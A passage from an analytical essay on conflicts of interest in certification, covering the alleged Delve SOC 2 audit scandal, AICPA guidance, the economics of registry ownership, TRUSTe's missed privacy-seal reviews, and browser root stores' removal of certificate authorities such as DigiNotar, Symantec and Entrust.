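| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions | Licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue every final report | Clients received a draft report before the auditors issued the final one |
| The reports are copies | Platforms use fixed sets of controls, so overlap is normal, and the templates came from auditors | The reports came from templates |
| Delve supplied fake evidence | Pre-filled documents are starting points that clients must edit | Delve supplied pre-filled board minutes, policies and forms |
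| Almost every client went to two firms | Clients may choose any auditor or one from Delve's network | Delve introduced clients to auditors |
| The leak exposed a fraud | An attacker bought Delve's service under false pretenses and stole data for a smear campaign | The spreadsheet was Delve's own |

As Delve describes its process, the draft report exists before the auditors independently test the controls. That order could be harmless if the draft contained only the client's sections, or if the auditors rewrote the rest after testing. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports for a few clients, including Ziina and Cluely, and found no change to the text apart from a digital signature. Delve has not explained how independent testing could produce the same results for so many companies.

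Kaushik also conceded that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered every active customer a free new audit, began removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, gave clients a direct line to their auditors and halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". The halt shows that Delve's software had been involved in the auditors' part of the work, but none of this proves fraud, since a company under attack might do the same to calm its customers.

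The auditors' working papers could settle most of the dispute. If Accorp kept separate test records for each client, with evidence specific to that client, Delve's account is largely right. If no such records exist, the signed reports described work that nobody did, which would be fraud as well as a conflict of interest. As Chio noted, the allegations were still unproven in late May 2026.

### Clients, investors and lawsuits

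Y Combinator quietly dropped Delve from its program, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that the AI companies Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x said they were moving to rival platforms. Lovable's position differed from that of some other clients. Its report came from Prescient Assurance, and DeepDelver thought that firm's tests were specific to Lovable, even though the description of Lovable's system came from Delve's template.

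At least one lawsuit names Delve because of a breach at another company. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed a breach that came through LiteLLM, a widely used AI tool (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). LiteLLM's maker, BerriAI, had used Delve to get its compliance certificates. Compliance Hub lists five suits over the breach. The first names only Mercor, but another also names BerriAI and Delve. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a class action against Delve was filed in federal court in Northern California on 21 April 2026. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software, so it has an interest in the story of a silenced insider, but the filing date is easy to check.

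People suing Delve over Mercor's breach would have to show that a false report led to the theft. That will be hard, because a company with an honest SOC 2 report can still suffer a breach. Delve's clients may be easier to sue, since they made the security promises to their own customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on companies that relied on the reports. DeepDelver admits that its own company knowingly sent buyers false answers, such as a claim that it had undergone a 200-hour penetration test.

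### Why the existing checks missed it

An audit firm normally has a peer review every three years. The reviewer, another accountant, reads working papers, interviews staff and must include SOC 2 work if the firm does any. Until this year, that could mean reading one SOC 2 file. A copied report may look adequate to a reviewer who has no other report to compare it with. The reviewed firm also usually chooses and pays its reviewer, so peer review has its own issuer-pays conflict.

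The peer review program was built for the whole accounting profession, and SOC 2 is a small part of it. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, searched 24,041 peer review records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, a competitor of Delve. The AICPA had already warned reviewers in December 2022 about auditors who rely too heavily on SOC 2 tools without testing whether the tools work, according to its *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles*.

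Even public officials see only part of what peer reviewers find. New York's Peer Review Oversight Committee (2026) reported that the body running most New York firms' reviews gave it limited information in 2025, in line with the AICPA's standards, and that its staff had to look for other sources. Still, new state rules let the committee refer significantly more firms for discipline that year.

A state license lets a firm sign reports, but the state doesn't check each one. Jeff Cook, an auditor who sits on the SOC 2 Working Group, told the Journal of Accountancy that people should report firms that break the standards to the state board. So a state board would often need a complaint before it acted. The client has little reason to complain about an easy audit, and other readers of the report see too little to know that anything is wrong.

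Some buyers looked beyond the SOC 2 report. DeepDelver's company lost sales when customers asked for its penetration test report and latest risk assessment, which it could not honestly provide. Other customers never opened the SOC 2 report. A buyer with several suppliers on the same platform could have compared their reports, and experienced auditors knew what to look for. In February 2026, about six weeks before DeepDelver published, Terry O'Brien of Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that some reports were obvious templates, identical except for the client's logo. O'Brien did not name a platform, and Schellman competes with the cheap auditors, but the description closely matches what DeepDelver later alleged.

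All three checks examine one firm or one report at a time. The copying became visible only when a leak let someone compare hundreds of reports, much as the leniency in CDO ratings became visible only when Griffin and Tang compared hundreds of deals.

### The AICPA's response

In April 2026 the AICPA addressed auditors' ties with platforms. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists arrangements that can threaten independence, including getting a large share of referrals from one platform, packages in which the platform sets the audit fee, deadlines set without regard to the auditor's judgment, and contracts that bar either side from criticizing the other. It also warns that auditors may break the profession's code by guaranteeing a clean report or letting a platform guarantee one on their behalf. A week later, the AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) discussed the same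 arrangements further.

This guidance addresses independence directly, but it applies the existing code and sets no new limits. An auditor has to identify a threat, decide whether it is significant, apply safeguards, and withdraw if the safeguards aren't enough. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one platform would therefore decide for itself whether that dependence affects its judgment. One firm could sincerely decide that getting 60 percent of its clients from one platform was acceptable, and another could decide the same about 95 percent. Separately, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Code of Professional Conduct*, the AICPA's ethics committee clarified its independence rules for this type of examination, effective 15 June 2026.

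The AICPA issued new guidance in May, telling peer reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough and that they should ask about the firm's platforms, its vendor relationships and whether its timetables are realistic. If the answers are worrying, the reviewer may compare about five engagements led by different partners with one another and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests would probably mean that the work does not meet professional standards, which can lead to a bad review and compulsory follow-up. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), AICPA staff planned to start contacting reviewers of SOC 2 firms on 1 June.

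Comparing five files would have caught the copying that DeepDelver describes, where almost every report was the same. It would work less well against a firm that copied only some of its reports. Five reports picked at random would include at least two copies about 81 percent of the time if half were copies, but only about 26 percent of the time if a fifth were. A firm reviewed just before the guidance came out might not face the new comparison until 2029.

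The AICPA is also considering a SOC Quality Center, which could give participating firms a badge of quality. Buyers would then have to judge how strictly the AICPA awards the badge to firms that may also be its members.

In October 2026 the AICPA published draft criteria for SOC 2. The draft reorganizes the criteria to make reports easier to read and adds points on AI, including model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and the risks of automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the criteria would apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). These changes could make a SOC 2 report more informative about a product like Docket. They don't affect the auditor's independence, because the criteria cover what Harrow's controls should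 achieve, not who may introduce, pay or instruct the auditor.

The AICPA's rules also bind accountants, not software companies. Even if Delve did everything DeepDelver alleges, the AICPA could discipline the members who signed the reports but would have no such power over the platform that drafted them or over its trust pages. DeepDelver compared 322 public trust pages of Delve's SOC 2 clients and found the same 51 controls on 321 of them. A new client could publish a page full of green check marks before doing any of the work. Delve later redesigned the pages and dropped the claim that it monitored the controls live, but DeepDelver says a client could still publish a full set of check marks without doing the work.

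## What owning the registry adds

As with Delve's trust pages, whoever keeps the public list controls what relying parties see, even if someone else issues the verdict. An assessor that owns the list also decides who may appear on it and for how long. These decisions matter more once buyers depend on the list.

### How a list becomes hard to leave

The company ISN runs ISNetworld, a database of contractors' safety records, insurance certificates and training documents. According to ISN's *Contractor Management Platform for Hiring Clients*, 900 companies use it to manage 90,000 contractors and suppliers. One user is Canadian Nuclear Laboratories (CNL). According to CNL's *Contractor Management*, contractors about to win work must first register with ISN, for a yearly fee, unless CNL exempts them. ISN's *Simplifying the Qualification Process for Contractors and Suppliers* explains that ISN's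 staff check the documents, so ISN both assesses contractors and runs the registry. Both the hiring companies and the contractors pay ISN. The checks may be excellent, but a contractor who thought otherwise could not leave ISN without losing CNL's business.

Some buyers require an independent audit without naming a registry. The University of Pennsylvania's *Minimum Requirements for Third Parties During Assessment* automatically gives an "Unsatisfactory" status to a supplier without a current independent audit report, such as a SOC 2 Type II or ISO 27001 report. Suppliers can choose their assessor under that rule, but they could not if it named a single registry.

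In *Intermediaries Revisited*, Barnett (2011) argues that the costs of switching certifiers reinforce each other on the two sides of the market. In business credit reporting, companies have little reason to send their records to a new agency if everyone who might look them up searches only Dun & Bradstreet, the dominant one. Managers who check suppliers also have a personal reason to stay with the dominant agency. If a supplier fails, a manager who used the best-known list has an excuse, while one who chose a newer and better list would have to justify the choice.

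Suppose 50 shops use Docket and 45 of them check only registry A, which charges Harrow $8,000 a year. Registry B does the same job for $3,000. Moving to B would save Harrow $5,000 a year, but if each shop brings in $2,000 a year, losing three of the 45 would cost it $6,000. A shop that moved to B on its own would no longer see products listed only on A. Harrow and the shops might therefore all prefer B and still stay with A. Barnett concludes that a dominant certifier will let quality slip just up to the point where its users would rather risk switching to another certifier.

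No AI registry seems to have this kind of hold yet, but a few large buyers or insurers could give one that hold by naming it in their contracts.

### What the owner can do with the list

The most obvious power is deciding which products to list. An owner that also assesses products has a reason to lower its standards, like any assessor paid by the companies it assesses. It can also refuse to list products certified by rival assessors, so that makers who want a listing have to buy its own certificate. However, the owner does not want the list to become worthless. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) models a monopoly certifier whose profit rises with its reputation for accuracy up to a point and then falls, because greater accuracy attracts makers of good products but can drive away makers of bad ones, who also pay.

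The owner can openly sell higher positions in the registry as advertising, or quietly favor its assessment clients, much as an app store can favor its own apps. Paid positions are a poor guide to quality. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that search engine advertisements tended to be less safe than the ordinary results for the same searches. *Quality Certificates Alleviate Consumer Aversion to Sponsored Search Advertising* uses a glitch that removed the quality certificates from every listing on a large shopping site. Shoppers disliked advertisements, but less so when the product had a certificate, and certificates increased advertising sales. An owner that sells positions therefore has a second reason to be generous with certificates.

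*Selling Certification, Content Moderation, and Attention* (Bar-Isaac, Deb and Mitchell, 2025) models a platform that earns the most by giving both better certificates and more views to the content providers who will pay more. According to the paper, a rule enforcing accurate certificates could hurt consumers, because inflated certificates help pay for more varied content. That argument suits videos better than refund agents, because a dull video wastes a few minutes, while a retailer that picks the wrong agent may leak its customers' addresses.

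The registry's owner controls the default view, which visitors see before they apply any filters. The owner decides whether expired entries stay visible, whether self-assessments appear next to outside audits, and how unassessed products are labeled. The same product could be labeled "not yet assessed" in gray or "unverified" in red, but the red label will sell more assessments. Defaults have even more influence on purchasing software that checks only whether Docket has an entry, since no person sees what kind of entry it is.

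A registry owner that sells data has to keep some of it off the free pages. Stahl and Strausz (2017) found that a certifier gains from obstructing transparency if buyers pay for certification, but not if sellers do. A registry could show scores for free and charge for test dates, or tell subscribers about a delisting a week before everyone else. The owner also knows which companies have failed an assessment and whose certificates are about to expire, which gives it sales leads for its own assessment or repair business.

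Finally, the owner chooses how much evidence an entry shows. If entries contain only a mark, nobody can tell the owner's 100-trial certificates from a rival's 1,000-trial ones, which benefits an owner that sells the shorter test. But there are also honest reasons to publish little. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, argue that simple grades can inform the public better than exact ones when certification is voluntary. A company with a middling product might apply for a plain pass but would stay away if the certifier published its score of 61 out of 100. They note that Underwriters Laboratories usually keeps exact test results confidential.

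### Why owners rarely delist

Removing an entry costs the registry's owner money at once, while leaving a bad one in place may never cost it anything. Suppose Harrow pays the registry $8,000 a year and would stay for four more years. Delisting Docket, which is faulty, then loses the registry $32,000. A 5 percent chance that Harrow sues, in a case costing $200,000, adds an expected $10,000. Keeping Docket costs the registry money only if somebody traces a harm to the entry. If there is a 1 percent chance of a $500,000 loss, the expected cost is $5,000. Delisting therefore has an expected cost of $42,000, more than eight times that of keeping Docket.

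A registry owner that also certified Docket has a further reason to delay delisting it. The delisting may show that the owner's own certificate was wrong, and other buyers will then ask about its other certificates. A registry that only lists other firms' verdicts can blame the assessor. The conflict is also weaker if the registry's owner doesn't depend on fees from the firms it lists, as with the browser makers that keep lists of trusted certificate authorities.

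In practice, an owner can avoid deciding whether to delist a company by marking its entry "under review", granting a grace period, or letting the certificate expire on its normal date. The owner then admits nothing and gives nobody grounds to sue. Some delay is fair because a mistaken delisting could ruin a small company, but the furniture retailer keeps relying on the entry in the meantime.

A registry owner can expect to lose almost nothing by keeping a bad entry. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) observed that TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, prohibited users from relying on its certificates. Its competitor BBBOnLine, the Better Business Bureau's online seal program, disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman suggested holding certifiers liable if they fall short of a reasonable standard of care, which would make it more costly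 to leave bad entries in place.

### Pressing companies that never applied

A registry that grades companies without asking them can instead make money from low grades. Suppose it publishes a D for Docket, and its sales staff then offer Harrow an assessment. If the D would drive away three shops worth $2,000 a year each, Harrow should be willing to pay up to $6,000 a year to remove it, whether or not it is deserved. The sales staff don't need to make a threat if Harrow suspects that customers get better grades.

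Barnett lists the Better Business Bureau, which rates businesses and charges those it accredits, among certifiers that critics have accused of failings such as self-dealing and laxity. AI Clear, which offers free grades and paid certification, could similarly pressure those it grades to buy certification, though nobody has shown that it does.

Banning uninvited grades would be a mistake because they reach companies with something to hide, as do the bond ratings that Moody's and S&P publish unasked. It would be more useful to compare how often customers and non-customers with the same poor grade are later upgraded. Suppose 200 companies get a D and 50 of them become customers. If 30 of those 50 rise to a B within a year, and 15 of the other 150 do, the rates are 60 and 10 percent. The customers may really have improved, so a researcher would also have to check whether their products or disclosures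 changed before their grades did.

### A certifier that profits by revealing little

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) provides a theory for the owner's choice of evidence. It models a monopoly certifier that can discover the quality of any product and commits in advance to what it will publish. In a class of such markets, the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard.

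To see why, suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to a buyer, with every value equally likely, and only the maker knows the value. Buyers assume that an uncertified product is worth nothing. The certifier charges every applicant the same fee F. If it publishes exact values, a maker applies only if its product is worth more than F, so the certifier's average income per maker is

F × (1 − F/100).

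This is highest at F = $50, when half the makers apply and the average income is $25.

Now suppose the certifier approves everyone and publishes only that the maker hired it. Buyers pay $50 for a certified product, which is its average value. If the fee is just under $50, every maker applies, because it would get nothing without a certificate. The certifier earns almost $50 per maker, twice as much as before, and buyers learn nothing. Even the maker of a $90 product gets only $50 and pays nearly all of it to the certifier. If some products did more harm than good, the certifier would add a pass mark just high enough to exclude them.

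The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Makers in the example can't change the quality of their products. When they can, Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier improves both information and quality, although quality stays lower than it would be if buyers knew everything. Buyers in the example are also assumed to be indifferent to risk. Quesada and Peyrache, in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, extend Lizzeri's model and link the certifier's silence to that assumption. The economist Weksler summarizes their later work as predicting partial disclosure when buyers dislike risk.

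The flat fee matters too. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier whose fee depends on the result can earn just as much while revealing everything. In the example, it would publish each exact value and charge the maker nearly all of it, again averaging almost $50. In the model, requiring flat fees in advance, as some regulators wanted for rating agencies, makes certificates less informative. But those regulators wanted flat fees to prevent inflated results, and the certifier in the model never lies about what it finds.

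The most important assumption for registries is that buyers think the worst of anything uncertified. In *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026), buyers don't necessarily do so. A landowner wants to sell a plot worth $1 million if the ground is stable and nothing if it isn't, and everyone puts the chance of stability at 75 percent. (The paper sets the full value at 1; the dollars are added here.) An engineer can test the ground. If builders expect a report, they pay nothing for a plot without one, so the engineer can charge up to $750,000 for the test. If they don't expect one, they will pay $750,000 without it. A good report then adds only $250,000, and the chance of getting one is 75 percent, so the test is worth $187,500 to the owner.

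The same test is worth four times as much when buyers expect it. A registry owner therefore has good reason to lobby for contracts and purchasing software that require a registry entry, even if it never improves its assessments.

Haghpanah and colleagues also reach a more hopeful conclusion than Lizzeri. An engineer who can't control what builders expect can count on only about $187,500 from selling a single report, but about $250,000 from selling separate reports on sinkholes and soil. As the number of reports grows, the most profitable design reveals the land's value completely. Unlike Lizzeri's sellers, their seller doesn't know at first the quality of what it is selling. Harrow is somewhere in between, since it knows Docket's design but perhaps not its error rate.

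### What a second certifier changes

Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. If a rival offers to publish exact values for $5, the maker of the $90 product can keep $85 instead of almost nothing, so it switches. Even if the first certifier also cuts its fee to $5, makers of products worth more than $50 still prefer to have the exact value published. Buyers then expect a product with the vague certificate to be worth only $25, so makers of products worth more than $25 switch too. This continues until the vague certificate is worth almost nothing.

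The argument holds only if buyers will read the rival's scores. If the retailer's software accepts only the first registry, a $90 product with an exact score in the rival registry still goes unlisted. The rival must also report honestly, but credit rating agencies competing for bond issuers' business had reason to give generous ratings.

The sports card market offers a small real-world test of Lizzeri's result, because one professional grading firm operated there alone before others entered. In the field experiments reported in *That's News to Me*, Jin, Kato and List found that the first firm's grades gave inexperienced traders new information but added little for experienced dealers. So a monopolist did reveal something useful, contrary to the extreme version of Lizzeri's result.

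### TRUSTe and the privacy seal

TRUSTe combined most of the powers described above. It started in 1997 as a nonprofit and became a for-profit company in July 2008. Websites that met its privacy requirements displayed a seal that linked to a page on TRUSTe's site listing the holder's name, its seals and their validity dates. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) noted in *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* that TRUSTe controlled the design of the seals and the content of that page. TRUSTe also sold companies monitoring tools and compliance controls, and it charged up to $7,999 a year for certification.

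#### Were certified sites safer?

Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most visited. The measure of trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites automatically. It entered a fresh email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed, and it installed programs on virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

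| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy among them | Untrustworthy among all other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Fifty of TRUSTe's members failed, but only about 23 would have if they had failed at the same rate as other sites. Large interactive sites have more ways to fail an automated test, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant. Edelman attributes it to adverse selection, meaning that the companies most eager to buy a lenient certificate are those that most need to look trustworthy.

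TRUSTe's membership also seems to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measure, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (The earlier figure of 5.4 percent covers only members among the most visited sites.) Edelman had to assume that sites had not changed their behavior since joining, so this trend is weaker evidence than the earlier comparison.

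BBBOnLine checked applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Three failures are too few to prove that its members were better than average, and among the complex sites they looked slightly worse, though not significantly so. The program also stayed small. It issued 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually closed to new ones.

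TRUSTe rarely delisted members. Edelman found only two reported revocations in its first ten years. Users had sent it 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and by its own account none of them required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's study when it first circulated. It said 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and every certified site had to change something first. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy, and said TRUSTe tended to err toward trusting companies and SiteAdvisor toward distrusting them. This is a fair objection, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answered that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct.

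TRUSTe also said that users' complaints had led it to expel Gratis Internet publicly before New York sued that company. This seems inconsistent with the complaint reports, perhaps because TRUSTe did not update them between June 2004 and spring 2006. In a comment below the reply, Carolyn Hodge of TRUSTe wrote that "our job is to make companies change thier practices". This is the best argument for delisting slowly, since a company that has lost its seal no longer has to listen to TRUSTe. Hodge added that companies Edelman had pointed out were no longer in the program.

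TRUSTe said that FunWebProducts, one of the four untrustworthy sites Edelman named, had never been certified and had appeared on the customer list because of a database error. If so, TRUSTe had publicly vouched for a company it had never approved, and an outsider noticed the error.

#### The rechecks that never happened

TRUSTe's program required each member to be recertified every year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe did not conduct the annual review in more than 1,000 instances from 2006 until January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe kept certifying clients whose privacy policies still described it as a nonprofit, in some cases until fall 2013.

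TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed review. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that the company settled without admitting wrongdoing. In March 2015 the FTC (2015) approved the final order, which bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programs.

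In its defense, TRUSTe (2014) said that it had missed less than 10 percent of its scheduled reviews, which implies that it had scheduled more than 10,000. The missed reviews were all for clients with multi-year agreements, and TRUSTe said it had since fixed the process. Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014) quotes TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, as saying that the company reviewed these clients when their agreements came up for renewal. Since more than 90 percent of them had two-year contracts, most got a review every other year.

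The lapse may have been an administrative error, as Babel's account suggests. By that account, TRUSTe also reviewed clients when they were about to sign a new contract and skipped reviews in years when no contract was due. A visitor who clicked on the seal in one of those years could not have known that the review had been skipped, because the page, as the FTC described it, gave a validity date but not the date of the last review.

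TRUSTe depended on its members' fees both as a nonprofit and as a for-profit company. The missed reviews began while it was still a nonprofit, and Edelman's membership data date from the same period. Barnett thinks nonprofit certifiers fail less often because nobody can take the profits, which may be true on average.

TRUSTe's next case concerned its FTC-approved program through which children's websites could show that they complied with US privacy law. In April 2017, New York's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan "most or all" of the children's pages of its 32 customers for tracking software (Hunton, 2017). TRUSTe had also accepted clients' assurances that the trackers it did find were legal, according to InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017). TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to scan more thoroughly.

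The company, now called TrustArc, launched its *Responsible AI Certification* in March 2024 (TrustArc, 2024). The same firm provides the assessment, gap analysis, "remediation insights", TRUSTe seal and annual review. It also promised annual reviews under its old program, so a buyer who sees the seal on an AI product should ask for the date of the last review.

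## Certificate authorities: a registry kept by someone other than the issuer

TRUSTe awarded its seals and also kept the list of companies that held them. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, depend most on a list kept by browser and operating-system makers, who have removed several authorities that had passed audits.

### How a browser decides that a website is genuine

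Suppose a shop manager logs in to Docket's website from a café. Someone who controls the café's network could send the manager to a copy of the site and collect the password. To prevent this, Harrow gets a certificate, a small file that ties the site's address to a public key. The matching private key is a very large secret number that only Harrow's server should hold.

Harrow asks a certificate authority for a certificate and shows that it controls the address, for example by placing a code from the authority on the site. The authority then signs the certificate with its private key. Anyone can check the signature with the authority's public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

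When the manager's browser connects, Harrow's server sends the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the address, the expiry date and the signature, then whether it should accept the authority. Authorities usually sign with an intermediate certificate, which a root certificate has signed. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) explains that this chain of certificates is valid only if it leads to a root certificate in the root store, the list of trusted roots kept by the browser or the operating system. The browser may also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, canceling it before its expiry date.

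Mozilla, Apple, Microsoft and Google each keep a root store. Their rules for adding and removing authorities differ, and *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) attributes the growing differences between their lists partly to politics and business. According to Mithun MK's *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*, about a hundred organizations are trusted by every major browser.

A certificate proves that Harrow controls the address. Like DigiCert's passports for AI agents, it reveals nothing about how often Docket refuses valid refunds.

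### Who pays whom

| Role | Who holds it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Checking websites and issuing certificates | Certificate authority | The website, though some authorities charge nothing |
| Auditing the authority | An accounting or certification firm | The authority |
| Keeping the root store | Browser or operating-system maker | The maker, out of its other income |
| Watching for faults | Researchers, rival authorities, monitoring companies | Themselves or their customers |

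Issuer-pays therefore applies at two levels, because Harrow chooses and pays the authority that checks it, and the authority chooses and pays its auditor. But the browser maker that owns the root store takes no fee from either, so it loses no fees when it removes an authority. In the earlier example, lost fees made up $32,000 of the $42,000 that delisting Docket would cost its registry. If the browser maker leaves a bad authority in place, its own users have their passwords stolen, and they can switch browsers.

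Removing an authority is still disruptive, because visitors to any site that uses it will see a warning instead of the page. The disruption grows with the authority's size.

### Why one weak authority endangers every site

Any trusted authority can sign a certificate for any address. Harrow might buy from the most careful authority in the world, and a thief could still get a false certificate for Docket's address from the most careless. If 100 authorities each had a 1 percent chance per year of a failure that let someone do this, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be

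1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

So Harrow gains almost no protection by paying more for a rigorous authority, and will sensibly choose a cheap or convenient one. Customers can't reward rigor here even if they can recognize it, so the root stores are left to enforce it.

*F-PKI* (2021) proposes letting a browser maker or user name some authorities as "highly trusted" for particular addresses. The browser would refuse any certificate that conflicted with one from those authorities. A careful authority could then sell this extra protection. The major browsers have not adopted the idea.

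### DigiNotar and the false Google certificate

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that served ordinary websites and the Dutch government. An intruder was in its systems by 17 June 2011 and made the first false certificate on 10 July. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* gives the total as 531 certificates for 344 domain names. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July but did not warn the browser makers. It revoked the false certificates it could find, but couldn't find them all because some of its servers' logs were partly missing.

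One of the certificates DigiNotar missed covered Google's addresses. Computers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, so DigiNotar's records showed who had encountered this one. Between 4 and 29 August, DigiNotar received queries about it from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99 percent of them in Iran, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Whoever held the certificate could pose as Google to those people and read their email.

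The attack came to light in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome, which checked Google's own sites against a short list of their keys. Browser makers started blocking DigiNotar within days. Mozilla first spared the certificates on Dutch government sites, at the government's request, but blocked those too about a week later. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September, as iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* recounts.

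PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified that DigiNotar's system for issuing certificates met the European standards. Its earlier audit report, from December 2008, contained the usual warning that "errors or fraud may occur and not be detected".

### Certificate Transparency, step by step

DigiNotar could hide its false certificates because nobody outside had a list of what it had issued. Google created Certificate Transparency after the breaches of 2011, which had also hit the authority Comodo. It now works like this:

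1. Before the authority issues Harrow's certificate, it sends a nearly finished copy to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt with the time on it, which commits the log to adding the certificate, normally within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the receipts into the finished certificate and gives it to Harrow.
4. The manager's browser looks for receipts from logs that its maker accepts, and refuses the certificate if there are too few. Safari requires at least two for a certificate that lasts less than 15 months, according to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024).
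5. The log adds the certificate to its permanent record.
6. Harrow, or a monitoring service that Harrow uses, searches the logs for certificates on its address that it never ordered.

The logs are append-only, so a log's operator can add entries but can't quietly change or delete old ones. The log computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single one covers the whole log. The operator signs and publishes that final fingerprint. Altering an old entry would change the final fingerprint, and anyone who had kept an earlier copy could prove the tampering. Checking that a certificate is in the log takes only one fingerprint from each level of pairing, so a log of a billion certificates needs about log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 30 fingerprints, or roughly one kilobyte.

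A false certificate that works in a major browser now leaves public evidence, whether it was issued through fraud or by mistake, but the logs don't prevent it from being issued. A thief can use a logged certificate until somebody notices it and the browsers block it. Only Harrow knows which certificates it ordered, so the log doesn't show which ones are false. If Harrow never checks the log, a false certificate may go unnoticed.

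### Symantec's long removal

Symantec was one of the largest authorities, with more than 30 percent of all valid certificates in early 2015. That September, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that Symantec's staff had made as a test. Symantec searched its records and found thousands more unauthorized test certificates. Google then insisted that Symantec log every new certificate from June 2016.

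In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a log-monitoring service, found another batch of faulty Symantec certificates. Some came from CrossCert, a South Korean partner that checked applicants on Symantec's behalf. Symantec counted 127 faulty certificates. Google's engineers said at least 30,000 were in doubt, because Symantec had not properly supervised the partners that approved them. Symantec called Google's account exaggerated and misleading, but it ended the partner program. It also conceded that the assurances from its partners' auditors had needed much closer oversight than it expected.

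In March 2017 Google proposed that Chrome gradually stop trusting Symantec certificates. In April 2018 Chrome began rejecting those issued before June 2016, which Symantec had not been required to log, and in October 2018 it rejected the rest. By then DigiCert had bought Symantec's certificate business. In *The Entrust Distrust*, a later webinar for customers of Entrust, the next authority to be distrusted, DigiCert advertised that it had "helped thousands navigate the Symantec distrust".

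### Entrust and the removals of 2025

Entrust lost its place without any known attack. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces its problems with Mozilla and other root stores back to 2020. In early 2024, for example, Entrust found that about 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required field. Under the rules, it had five days to revoke them, but it at first declined because replacing them would disrupt its customers.

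On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, a change it postponed once, to 12 November (Google, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2024). Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that there had been "no security implications" (statement reprinted in Red Sift, *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*). He may well have been right that nobody had come to harm, but Google argued that an authority that won't follow the rules on minor faults can't be relied on in a serious one.

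Chrome kept accepting certificates that Entrust had logged before the cut-off. Certificates could then last up to 398 days, so the last of these could have remained in use until December 2025. Chrome based the cut-off on the timestamps in the log receipts because an authority can write a false issue date on a certificate. Mozilla found in 2016 that the Chinese authority WoSign had done this.

On 30 May 2025 Google told two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary, that Chrome would reject certificates they issued after 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) applies the root store policy's requirement that an authority bring Chrome's users more value than risk. The authority therefore has to prove that it belongs in the store, whereas TRUSTe's members kept their seals unless somebody built a case against them.

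### eMudhra: the private key was the number 4

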